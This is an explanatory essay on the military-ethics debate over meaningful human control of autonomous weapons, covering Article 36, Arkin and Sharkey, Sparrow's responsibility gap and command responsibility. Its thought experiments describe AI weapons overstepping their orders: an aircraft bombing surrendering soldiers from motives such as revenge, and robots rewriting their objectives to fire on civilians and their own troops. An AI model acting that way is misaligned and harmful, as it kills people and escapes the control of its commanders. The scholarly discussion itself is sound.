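# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons: the debate among military ethicists

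## What is meaningful human control, and how did military ethicists come to debate it?

An autonomous weapon is one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", in the words of the US Department of Defense, quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Diplomats at the United Nations call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots.

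Meaningful human control is the demand that humans know enough about an attack, and have enough influence over it, for the attack to be truly their own act. Nobody has settled how much is enough. Military ethicists, a mixed group of officers, military academy teachers and philosophers, were arguing about the underlying problem before the phrase existed. In *Killer Robots* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*, 2007), Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity, and much of the later debate responds to that question.

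Writers on these weapons describe the human as in, on or out of a "loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it, and firing. A human in the loop approves each attack, as the crew of a remotely piloted Reaper drone does. A human on the loop supervises a weapon that attacks by itself, and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, the weapon attacks without anyone approving or supervising it.

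Ethicists judge such weapons mostly by jus in bello, the moral rules for conduct within a war, which international humanitarian law puts into legal form. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* records the basic disagreement between authors who hold that autonomous weapons cannot satisfy these rules and others who hold that even a limited ability to tell combatants from civilians might reduce civilian harm.

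### Article 36 and the phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation working on the legal control of weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (November 2012) had reported predictions that fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years. According to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), the group hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty banning such weapons, on 23 April 2013. Article 36 published a policy paper the same day.

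That paper, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), opens with a British defence minister's promise. Lord Astor of Hever had told Parliament a month earlier that weapons "will always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors, and had considered this lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war. Article 36 saw that Britain could take this step without breaking the promise, because some human sets the parameters of every weapon's mission, so "human control" in the thinnest sense rules out no weapon.

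Hence the adjective, and three requirements to give it content:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners must know about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both at once and later.
- **Action:** a human operator must take a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

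In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must, at a minimum, be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

Article 36's full demand was for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". One attack may include several target objects, but on this account control stops being meaningful when a weapon goes on to make several attacks that each need a timely assessment of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. Article 36 acknowledged that ship-mounted anti-missile systems and some sensor-fuzed munitions already attack when a sensor indicates a target. The argument that they are lawful depends on an operator who understands the sensor and limits where and for how long it works. The group asked the government to define those limits but proposed no figures.

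It also asked Britain to strengthen its pledge not to develop fully autonomous weapons and to accept the need for a treaty. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, had told Parliament in March 2013 that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. Article 36 responded that if the government thought the law already prohibited these weapons, it should support a treaty saying so, and if it thought the law allowed them, a new rule was needed to match its own pledge.

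The policy requests rest on an argument about what law is. The doctrine note treated distinction and proportionality as problems that were hard for a machine to solve, and predicted that the necessary artificial intelligence would arrive in less than 15 years. Article 36 denied that these problems had a solution. It argued that no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so people have to judge it, and that the rules get their force from people who could break them but choose not to. Better software does not weaken this argument, though it would weaken a complaint about poor sensors. Someone who cares only about how many civilians die may still find the argument irrelevant.

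Accounts of the phrase's origin differ slightly. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a survey of the concept, says that it has no single definitive originator. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, traces the term to Article 36's paper. Trabucco seems right about the wording, though the worry behind it is older, and the word "control" came from the British government.

Trabucco also objects to all three requirements, arguing that the law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to gather the information, that a compulsory human act gives up the advantage of autonomy, and that accountability comes after the event and so does not affect the weapon's behaviour. Requiring a human act does involve a real loss, but Article 36 was asking states to accept it. The objection to accountability is less convincing, because an officer who expects to answer for a strike has a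 reason to withhold it.

The phrase "meaningful human control" probably spread because it set no threshold. Governments that would never agree on how much control a commander needs can agree that there must be some. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were using the phrase without "over individual attacks", so it could mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or each attack. Human Rights Watch (2016) nonetheless told delegates to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for state talks, that agreement was emerging around it. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns (2017) called it a helpful tool for separating acceptable from unacceptable targeting.

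The United States preferred "appropriate human judgment", and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command". Neither term has so far replaced "meaningful human control". In November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still urged states, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to preserve meaningful human control, though the document's title refers to control "over the use of force" and not over individual attacks.

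### The societies and the journal

Military ethicists had their own forums long before the campaign began. Allhoff, Ford and Henschke (2017), in *The Asia-Pacific Chapter of the International Society for Military Ethics*, date the oldest to 1979, when a group of officers interested in professional ethics met at the Hastings Center in New York. They held a conference at an Alabama air base the next year, and the meetings became known as the Joint Services Conference on Professional Ethics (JSCOPE). In 2005 the group renamed itself the International Society for Military Ethics (ISME), partly to avoid questions about whether it had a government mandate. ISME's *Welcome to the Archive Site* describes the members as military professionals, academics and others.

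The European chapter, EuroISME, held its first conference at the École Militaire in Paris in June 2011 and registered under French law in January 2012. Armed forces usually provide the venue, and hosts have included the UK Defence Academy, the Serbian military academy and the Norwegian defence college. EuroISME's *Call for Papers Annual Conference*, for 2027, invites serving and retired military personnel and academics, and separately cadets, midshipmen and civilian students. For the Asia-Pacific chapter's October 2025 conference at the Korea Military Academy, *Meeting of the International Society for Military Ethics, Asia Pacific Chapter* listed autonomous weapons among the topics for papers.

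The *Journal of Military Ethics* is a peer-reviewed journal published by Taylor & Francis that covers both the decision to go to war and conduct within it. It has no visible formal tie to the societies. The journal's *About this journal* page names no society as owner or sponsor, and ISME's site only lists the journal among its links. EuroISME has its own book series with a different publisher, Brill, according to the resource page *EURO-ISME*.

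However, the people involved overlap a good deal. EuroISME's 2018 conference programme names James Cook of the US Air Force Academy, one of the journal's two editors in its 2021 list, and Shannon French, an associate editor, as ISME board members. It also names David Whetham of King's College London, who is on the journal's advisory board, as a EuroISME board member.

In July 2010 Martin Cook and Henrik Syse, then the journal's editors, explained in *What Should We Mean by 'Military Ethics'?* what they wanted to print. They wrote that military ethics is professional ethics, like medical or legal ethics, and exists to help people who are not ethicists do their jobs honourably. They did not want arguments between philosophers, however rigorous, unless those arguments could guide policymakers, commanders or operations. They also wanted criticism of the laws of war, which lag behind changing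 technology. For autonomous weapons, this meant that a paper could not stop at whether a machine is a moral agent, but had to be relevant to someone deciding whether to use one.

### Arkin and Sharkey in 2010

Later that year the journal devoted an issue to emerging military technologies. George Lucas of the US Naval Academy introduced it in *Postmodern War* (2010). It closed with *Executive Summary and Command Brief* (2010), in which the organisers of a Naval Academy conference summarised its results for the heads of the US Navy and Marine Corps. The issue also carried opposing views of autonomous weapons from two roboticists.

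In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology assumes that wars will continue and that armies will use autonomous robots in them. Arkin gives six reasons why the robots could behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Its sensors may eventually surpass human senses. It need not feel fear or anger. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already believes, which Arkin cites as a probable factor in the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine more information, faster, before firing. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their violations, and its presence might prevent some.

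Arkin bases the human half of the comparison on a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking people. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% would have treated all noncombatants as insurgents. Asked about a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant, 60% of Marines and 45% of soldiers did not agree that they would report it.

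These are good grounds for thinking that soldiers fall short, but Arkin had no comparable evidence about robots. The paper says that it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed, and it lists many unsolved problems: turning the laws of war into something a machine can reason with in real time, keeping behaviour within set ethical limits, correcting it after a violation, telling combatants from noncombatants, and making clear who is responsible. Some of the six advantages also do not require an autonomous weapon, since better sensors and a robot witness would help a soldier who still decided whether to fire.

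In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, addressed US military plans for robots that kill automatically. Such robots had featured in most of the US forces' roadmaps since 2004, with a staged move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop and then to full autonomy. Sharkey granted that this might bring considerable military advantages but warned that it could breach the principles of distinction and proportionality. He had already argued in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) that robots could not tell combatants from non-combatants or ensure that military advantage would outweigh civilian casualties. A later article, *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, called for a prohibition and argued that misunderstandings about the limits of robots and AI were a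 major obstacle to achieving it.

The 2010 paper raises two further objections, mainly about the people who use the weapons. Security and intelligence forces might use automated weapons to extend the legally questionable targeted killings already carried out with drones. Better technology would not remove this risk, since a robot that identifies its target flawlessly will still kill the wrong person if an agency has put the wrong person on its list. Sharkey also expected autonomy to worsen the moral disengagement that critics attributed to remote pilots.

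Arkin was also troubled by remote killing, and mentions operators in Nevada whose aircraft bombed Afghanistan and Iraq. Arkin thought distance had weakened people's restraint and wanted engineers to build restraint into the machine, the opposite of Sharkey's remedy. That works if restraint means following rules, but if it depends on someone feeling the seriousness of killing, removing the last person from the decision makes things worse.

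The two papers therefore left open what should happen if the robots became good enough. Heyns later argued that the rights to life and dignity count against full autonomy even if machines target better than humans and could save many lives.

Sharkey also connects the journal's debate with the campaign. In *Armed military robots* (2013), Altmann, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow recall that they met in Sheffield in September 2009, after reading one another's papers and finding that they had the same worries about armed unmanned systems. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control grew out of that meeting, and Article 36's staff were members by 2013.

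### On the conference programmes

By 2018 the phrase was in use at the societies' meetings. EuroISME's conference that year, held at the Spanish army's Infantry Academy in Toledo, was on *The Ethical Implications of Emerging Military Technologies* (2018). The draft programme lists a panel on lethal autonomous weapons systems, in which Bernhard Rinke was to speak on the discussion in moral philosophy, Bernhard Koch on "language and seduction", and Eric Germain on eight years of experience with the ethics of such weapons in the French defence ministry.

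Meaningful human control also came up in other sessions. Elke Schwarz was to speak on its "(im)possibility", and Deane-Peter Baker's talk, "What is 'Meaningful Human Control'?", was part of a panel on an international expert group that studies the regulation of autonomous weapons. The arms industry also took part, with a keynote on lobbying by a representative of the Thales Group. The programme lists the subjects of the talks but not their conclusions.

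ISME's recent announcements give the topic less room. *International Society for Military Ethics* gives moral injury as the theme of a June 2025 meeting, which the US Air Force Academy organised in Colorado Springs. ISME's *CFP* for June 2026, on irregular warfare, lists autonomous systems and AI with drones in the first of five focus areas.

EuroISME has kept returning to the subject. The Madrid programme, *Is Just War Doctrine keeping pace?* (2025), lists Lina Vidauskytė on the ethics of autonomous weapons and Maciej Zając on whether humanitarian law needs updating to deal with surrender to them. The provisional Amsterdam programme, *Ethical challenges to civil-military relations* (2026), lists Andrea Gentili on "embedding conscience" in lethal autonomous systems.

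No talk in either programme has "meaningful human control" in its title, although one Amsterdam panel adapted the phrase to "meaningful civilian control". Several titles concern AI that helps people decide, where a human formally remains in the loop. Ann-Katrien Oimann and Carl Ceulemans were to discuss due care in AI-assisted military decisions, and Anthony Longo was to discuss responsibility when humans work with swarms.

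## Does an autonomous weapon leave no one responsible?

"Killer Robots" came out in a general philosophy journal but quickly reached military ethicists. Sparrow's *Publications* lists a reprint in a 2008 anthology called *Military Ethics*. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, knew that robot weapons raised many other questions. In an interview for Gerhard Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), a collection published by Austria's Catholic military chaplaincy, he put the number at 23 or more. But he thought responsibility came first, because if nobody can justly answer for what these weapons do, armies should not use them and the other questions do not arise.

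The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A just war requires that someone can fairly answer for each death in it.
2. If a highly autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, the candidates are the people who programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. The programmers cannot fairly answer for it unless they were negligent.
4. The officer cannot fairly answer for it once the machine really chooses its own targets.
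5. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish a machine.
6. Therefore nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, and using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for killings in war, mainly because respect for the enemy requires it. He says that killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also gives a practical reason, which is that war crimes trials need a defendant. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, so his requirement rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

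### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow uses one case to test who could be held responsible. An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. There was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and the AI knew what the bombs would do. It also had reasons for the attack. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, wanted to frighten other soldiers watching, or sought revenge for robots the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. These details rule out a malfunction, but they also require a machine with something like motives.

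There are two objections to blaming the programmers, who are the obvious candidates. First, the manufacturer may have warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case those who use it anyway take on the risk. The second and more important objection is that a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison is generous to the programmers, because they build the machine for combat.

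Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. Sparrow thinks this works only up to some level of autonomy, because the officer's orders influence but do not determine what the machine does. The more autonomous the machine, the greater the risk that the officer is blamed for decisions they did not control. Sparrow does not say what that level is, and he admits that the sense in which the machine "could" attack the wrong target remains "somewhat mysterious". Critics who appeal to military hierarchy dispute his argument about the officer.

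Sparrow argues that a robot can be held responsible only if it can be punished, because holding someone responsible means treating them as deserving blame or praise, and therefore punishment or reward. People could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, send electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. In his view, none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered and its suffering mattered to people as human suffering does. They would have to be able to pity it, and to feel that they owed it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person, and its death would matter as much as a soldier's. That would defeat the purpose of building it, since armies want robots so that fewer soldiers die.

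Sparrow assumes, without much defence, that punishment requires suffering. Someone who thinks punishment exists to correct behaviour could say that reprogramming the machine is enough, though the relatives of the dead soldiers would probably disagree.

### The child-soldier comparison

On Sparrow's account, a machine can be too independent for anyone else to answer for it and still be unable to answer for itself. He argues that child soldiers are already in this position. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. This holds even though a child assassin may be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, because the child might still do something else. Yet children do not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to reach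 this position between tools and moral agents, and to stay there for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers can also count against him. When child soldiers kill civilians, most people blame the adults who armed them. Sparrow could reply that those adults are guilty of using children, which is a different wrong from each killing. That reply is plausible if the adults did not want the killing, but less so if they had every reason to expect it.

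Sparrow writes in his abstract that nobody can justly be held responsible for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes. He is more careful in his conclusion, where he accepts that an army can always decide to hold the commanding officer responsible, but says it may then punish the officer for something the officer could not control. He therefore concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

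### When the weapon is like artillery

Sparrow narrows the argument considerably by conceding that if autonomy means only that people cannot always predict what a weapon will do, then using it is like firing long-range artillery. Some shells will land off target, and the officer who decided to fire is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thought this was true of the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007.

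So the argument does not cover every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. One of Sparrow's examples is LOCAAS, a flying munition that the US Air Force was then developing. It was meant to search an area of 33 square miles for targets such as missile launchers and armoured vehicles, and choose which of three warhead configurations to use. Such a weapon would meet the Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon, but nothing in the description suggests that it would have motives like those of the machine in the surrender case.

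Sparrow resists extending the artillery comparison to future weapons. He argues that armies buy "smart" weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably, so it would be odd if more autonomy meant less confidence about where a weapon will strike. He infers that autonomy must involve real choice. But a weapon can be more accurate on average and still fail in ways that nobody foresees, so its autonomy may be no more than unpredictability. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later reply in the same journal, calls the responsibility-gap argument flawed and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

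### Do battle pressures remove human approval?

Sparrow also conceded that, in the short to medium term, the problem does not arise if a human approves every attack. The manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army project that relied heavily on robots, was quick to insist to him that a human would. Sparrow did not expect this to last. Combat was getting faster, especially in the air, and pilots might soon have less time to react than a human needs. Enemies could jam or attack the communications between a weapon and its operator. Once one country had weapons that worked without approval, others would have a strong incentive to follow.

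In *Robots and respect* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2016), Sparrow added more practical pressures towards autonomy. Satellite capacity limits how many drones can fly at once. Submarines have to avoid communicating before and during combat. Drone crews get bored and make mistakes, and they need salaries and medical care. Sparrow also rejected a compromise in which the weapon works alone but consults a human about difficult moral questions, because recognising that a question is difficult takes the same kind of judgement as answering it. An army that did not trust the weapon's answers could not rely on it to recognise when to consult a human.

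A Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 offers a test of the prediction. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), the operators had no control over the drones, which used AI to find fuel canisters near a petrol station. One exploded near people running for shelter and killed three. Moffett calls it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, though the civilians were not the target. *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist, 2026) summarises the *New York Times*'s reporting, which draws on Ukrainian investigators and on experts who examined the wreckage. Humans programmed the drone to fly towards the area, and the AI reportedly chose the object to attack.

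If that is right, no human approved the final choice, as Sparrow predicted. The need for speed was probably not much of a reason for this, because fuel canisters at a petrol station do not move. Vulnerable communications are a better explanation, and Rosenquist describes the war as a proving ground for weapons that can resist electronic countermeasures.

But the attack is poor evidence of a responsibility gap. People chose the area and trained the drones to attack fuel canisters, and Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. According to Moffett, the drone miscalculated its flight path, much as a shell can land off target. The officers who sent the drone are responsible under Sparrow's own comparison with artillery.

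Speed matters more in defence against missiles. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* says some weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, are so fast that they force humans out of moment-to-moment decisions, even though no one chose this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns of proposals to extend autonomous targeting from limited air-defence roles to ground operations and cities. An army often has more time to decide in those settings, so removing the human would be more of a choice.

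In other recent operations humans have kept the decision, but AI decision-support systems have changed how they make it by analysing data and recommending targets. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) notes reports that these systems played a central role in US and Israeli operations against Iran. It examines how they influence people's responses to recommendations and let armies find and attack lawful targets faster and on a larger scale. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Jessica Dorsey and a co-author complain that AI companies' "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons distract from the tools that already help to select and validate targets. Sparrow's prediction therefore looks right for some weapons but too simple as a general account.

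### Deciding on a machine's information

Sparrow recognized in 2007 that a version of the problem could remain when a human makes the final decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets data from radar and other sensors and displays each object as an icon showing whether it is probably friend or foe and how much of a threat it is. The pilot decides to fire, but if an icon is wrong, the pilot may kill the wrong people because of an error they had no time to check. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible and leaves the question open.

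If a human analyst had mislabelled the aircraft, investigators could question the analyst, but when a program has done it, they again have to decide whether the programmer, the officer or the machine is responsible.

The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* is more reassuring, at least about respect. It argues that to the extent that humans still make the decision to kill, they maintain respect for the people it affects. Much therefore depends on how much of the decision humans still make. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes a human who is only "nominally in charge" and works within limits that machines increasingly set. A pilot who has the time and information to overrule the computer is responsible in the ordinary way, but a pilot who lacks them is in much the same position as the officer whom Sparrow thought it unfair to blame.

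### From responsibility to respect

By 2016 Sparrow suspected that the responsibility argument needed a richer notion of autonomy than many planned weapons would satisfy. Some would have no agency and would simply carry out their users' intentions. He also conceded more to Arkin than other critics had, accepting that machines attacking submarines, aircraft or tanks in a defined area might distinguish military from civilian targets reliably, perhaps better than people. They would still find it hard to recognise surrender. But he did not accept that outperforming soldiers was enough, because a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused by the fact that others kill three.

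His new objection drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war people must treat those they attack as persons. An attack should express an attitude to the person and not just to the situation. Distinguishing combatants from civilians is part of this, because it acknowledges that someone may have a right not to be attacked. If a machine decides whom to kill, no human being relates to the victim as a person, so the attack is disrespectful even when the target is lawful.

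The objection is strongest if the robot itself kills. Sparrow admits that the robot may be only a tool, in which case the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it. The officer does not know who will die, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away.

Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Societies differ over what counts as mistreating a corpse, but where people share an understanding of what does, mistreating one expresses contempt. He cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to robots being allowed to kill, and interprets this as a belief that such killing is disrespectful. He thinks this can support a treaty ban, though he concedes that the case is then much weaker than critics of the weapons would like. The hostility might equally reflect a fear of malfunctions, and it could fade as the weapons become familiar.

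In *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply published in the same journal a few months later, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". They add that if an army could permissibly send soldiers but would expect to kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons, sending the weapons is consistent with respect. In a note, they mention an argument that armies exploit soldiers by making them carry moral responsibility for others, a practice that replacing soldiers with machines might end.

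The comparison with accepted weapons is a serious problem for Sparrow, but it need not favour autonomous ones. He had already observed that it might make people more uneasy about landmines. His rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. By this he means that using one is a moral tragedy even if it saves lives. His critics Jenkins and Purves think that lowering the risk to civilians can be a way of respecting them, while Sparrow thinks that the means of killing can be disrespectful whatever the number of deaths.

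In later work, Sparrow considers more than individual weapons. Sparrow and Henschke's *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* (2023) challenges the popular image of human-machine teams as centaurs, with a human head in charge of a stronger body. A minotaur reverses this, with an animal's head on a human body. The subtitle of Sparrow's *Robots and Respect Revisited*, "From Autonomous Weapon Systems to Autonomous Military Operations", indicates a similar shift.

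The essay probably dates from 2026. Ethics & International Affairs (2026) announced that its most cited articles would be revisited by their authors during the year, with AI in warfare among the subjects, and the journal's Spring 2026 issue does not include Sparrow's contribution. The wider focus suits decision-support systems, in which software draws up a list of targets and a human may approve every attack.

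## Can the chain of command supply the missing responsibility?

Armies already assign responsibility for killings through the chain of command, in which orders pass down the ranks and officers answer for what their subordinates do. Most replies to Sparrow rely on this system to dispute his premise that an officer cannot fairly be held responsible once a machine really chooses its own targets. Several of these replies appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* rather than the *Journal of Military Ethics*.

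The replies use "responsible" in at least three senses. In the case of the surrendering soldiers, someone might deserve blame for doing wrong. Someone might be legally liable, so that a court could convict them. Or someone might just have to answer for the deaths by explaining them to the relatives, losing a post or paying compensation. Governments and armies can make rules about who is liable and who must answer, but not about who deserves blame, because that depends on what people knew and did. Sparrow's argument is mainly about deserved blame.

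### Sharing responsibility through the ranks

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke (2013) describes the military hierarchy as a system that divides responsibility between decision-makers at different levels and limits the autonomy of its members. He argues that if an army uses autonomous weapons within this system, responsibility for the weapons' actions falls on their creators and on their military and civilian superiors.

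On Schulzke's account, several people could share the blame for the bombing of the surrendering soldiers, each for a different decision. The engineers would answer for building a machine that could treat revenge as a reason to attack, the officer for sending it where enemy soldiers might give up, and the minister for approving its use. But people can share blame only if some of them did something wrong. If they were all careful and the machine bombed the soldiers anyway, investigators may examine each decision and find no one to blame.

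In a short reply to the philosopher Isaac Taylor, Nathan Wood (2024) argues that, despite the hype about autonomy, there will almost always be a person who is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. That fits the drone attack on Zaporizhzhia, where people chose the area and the kind of target. Sparrow never denied that someone sent the aircraft in his case, but he disputes whether that person is responsible for everything that follows. An officer who posts a soldier to a checkpoint is responsible for the posting, but is responsible for a murder the soldier commits there only if the officer had some reason to expect it.

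### The commander who should have known

In *The Soldier's Share*, Kevin Schieman of the University of Notre Dame tries to supply that reason. The "soldier's share" is the responsibility that normally belongs to the person who does the killing. Schieman treats an autonomous weapon as a sophisticated tool that can do a task but has no moral understanding. In his view, whoever assigns the task must judge whether the weapon is fit for it, and is responsible for getting that judgement wrong.

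Schieman's main example is a human soldier, Steven Green, a US private in Iraq who took part with other soldiers in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and shot her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had waived his criminal record to let him enlist. Before the murders he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a combat stress screening form, he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". Schieman blames Green, and separately blames the officers who left him on duty, because they should have known he could not tell whom it was right to kill. He thinks a capable machine without moral understanding puts its commander in a similar position.

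By this standard, the officer who sent Sparrow's aircraft would answer for trusting a machine unfit to make decisions about prisoners. The comparison works when there were warning signs, but a new weapon might give far fewer of them than Green gave his superiors. Green also served a life sentence for his own part. His officers' blame was in addition to his, whereas an officer who sends a machine has to take on the soldier's share as well.

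Schieman's second example is the Captor, a US Navy mine of the late 1970s that launched a homing torpedo when it detected a target. The navy claimed that the mine could tell Soviet attack submarines from other ships by their sound. It must sometimes have been wrong, as every such system is, so commanders were responsible for placing it where and when it was least likely to sink a civilian ship. Schieman argues more generally that the worse a weapon is at interpreting a situation, the more tightly its commander must restrict where, when and against what it operates. Armies already limit soldiers' fire in these ways. In the surrender case, Schieman's rule would probably mean keeping the aircraft away from anywhere people might surrender.

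Sparrow could accept nearly all of this, since he already compared unpredictable weapons to artillery. He and Schieman disagree about an officer who tested the weapon properly, restricted it sensibly and had no sign that it would bomb prisoners. Schieman says that command has always been a heavy burden, and if holding the officer responsible is unfair, "so much the worse for fairness". But Sparrow's conclusion was that armies could not blame the officer fairly. Schieman's better argument is that such an officer would be rare, because a competent commander should not have trusted a weapon that can form a wish for revenge.

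### Command responsibility in law

Schieman also relies on the legal doctrine of command responsibility. Oimann and Salatino (2025), of the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, give its usual conditions in an article in *AI and Ethics*. The superior must have had actual control over a subordinate, known or had reason to know of the subordinate's crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

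A leading precedent is the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a US military commission sentenced to death for atrocities that Japanese troops committed in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. Schieman cites it to show that commanders are responsible for what they should have known. In Oimann and Salatino's more troubling account of the trial, the prosecutors had no evidence that Yamashita ordered the crimes or knew of them, and he said that broken communications had kept him from controlling his troops. Two US Supreme Court justices dissented. Yamashita's position, as he described it, resembles that of an officer who has lost contact with an autonomous weapon, so the precedent is a poor answer to the complaint that holding such an officer responsible is unfair.

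The doctrine also assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, notes that accidents involving military AI do not count as war crimes when no human had the necessary intent or knowledge. This is a problem for Schieman's combination of ideas. If the aircraft is a tool, it has committed no crime that the officer could have failed to prevent. If it is a subordinate, the officer is supposed to punish it, and Sparrow argued that nobody can punish a machine. The officer's moral duty to check that a weapon or a soldier is fit for a task still applies, but a criminal charge might fail.

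Heather Roff, in *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots*, rejects applying the doctrine of command responsibility to learning machines. In her scenario, set in 2034, several American robots rewrite their own mission objectives and fire on civilians and friendly troops. Roff argues that because of how such machines learn, the commander lacks both the knowledge and the control that the doctrine requires. She also rejects strict liability, or liability without fault, because it would undermine the whole doctrine.

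Roff's objection is stronger against convicting a commander than against morally blaming one. A commander who knows that a robot can rewrite its objectives knows an important risk of using it, and can be reckless in releasing it. But the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Schieman quotes, requires the commander to have had information that a subordinate "was committing or was going to commit" a breach. Knowing only that the machine is generally unpredictable may not meet that requirement.

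For this reason, lawyers have proposed changing the law. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that the theory of command responsibility "will need to shift". Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, propose adapting both command responsibility and accessory liability, which holds people responsible for helping with a crime. National law can also be an obstacle. Schieman points out that the US military's criminal code has no specific provision for prosecuting commanders for command responsibility. In the surrender case, then, the officer could be blameworthy for a reckless deployment and still have a defence in court.

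### Do commanders feel responsible?

The doctrine is meant to make commanders supervise their subordinates carefully. Oimann and Salatino ask whether psychological research on hierarchies supports applying the doctrine to machines. They rely mainly on three experiments by other researchers.

Kneer and Christen gave people in Japan, Germany and the United States Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon committing a war crime, and compared it with a version in which a human pilot did the same thing. Many participants were willing to hold the machine morally responsible, which Sparrow and most philosophers think makes no sense. Japanese participants judged the commander equally responsible in the two versions, while German and American participants held the commander more responsible for sending the machine than for sending the pilot. But participants consistently held the commander who sent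 the machine less responsible than the human pilot, so some of the pilot's responsibility had not passed to the commander.

In 2018, Caspar and colleagues studied people giving orders. Volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent and a victim, and the commander told the agent to give the victim painful electric shocks. The researchers asked participants how responsible they felt and measured their sense of agency, the feeling that an action is one's own, by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its result. People perceive that interval as shorter when they have acted themselves. The sense of agency was lower in agents who followed orders than in agents who chose freely, and lower in commanders when they had someone else give the shock than when they gave it themselves.

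A 2021 experiment used a similar method and added brain scans and recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Commanders who freely decided what to order showed less activity in regions linked to empathy than agents who freely decided what to do. Carrying out the act seemed to matter more for empathy than having the power to decide. However, commanders rated themselves more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a person.

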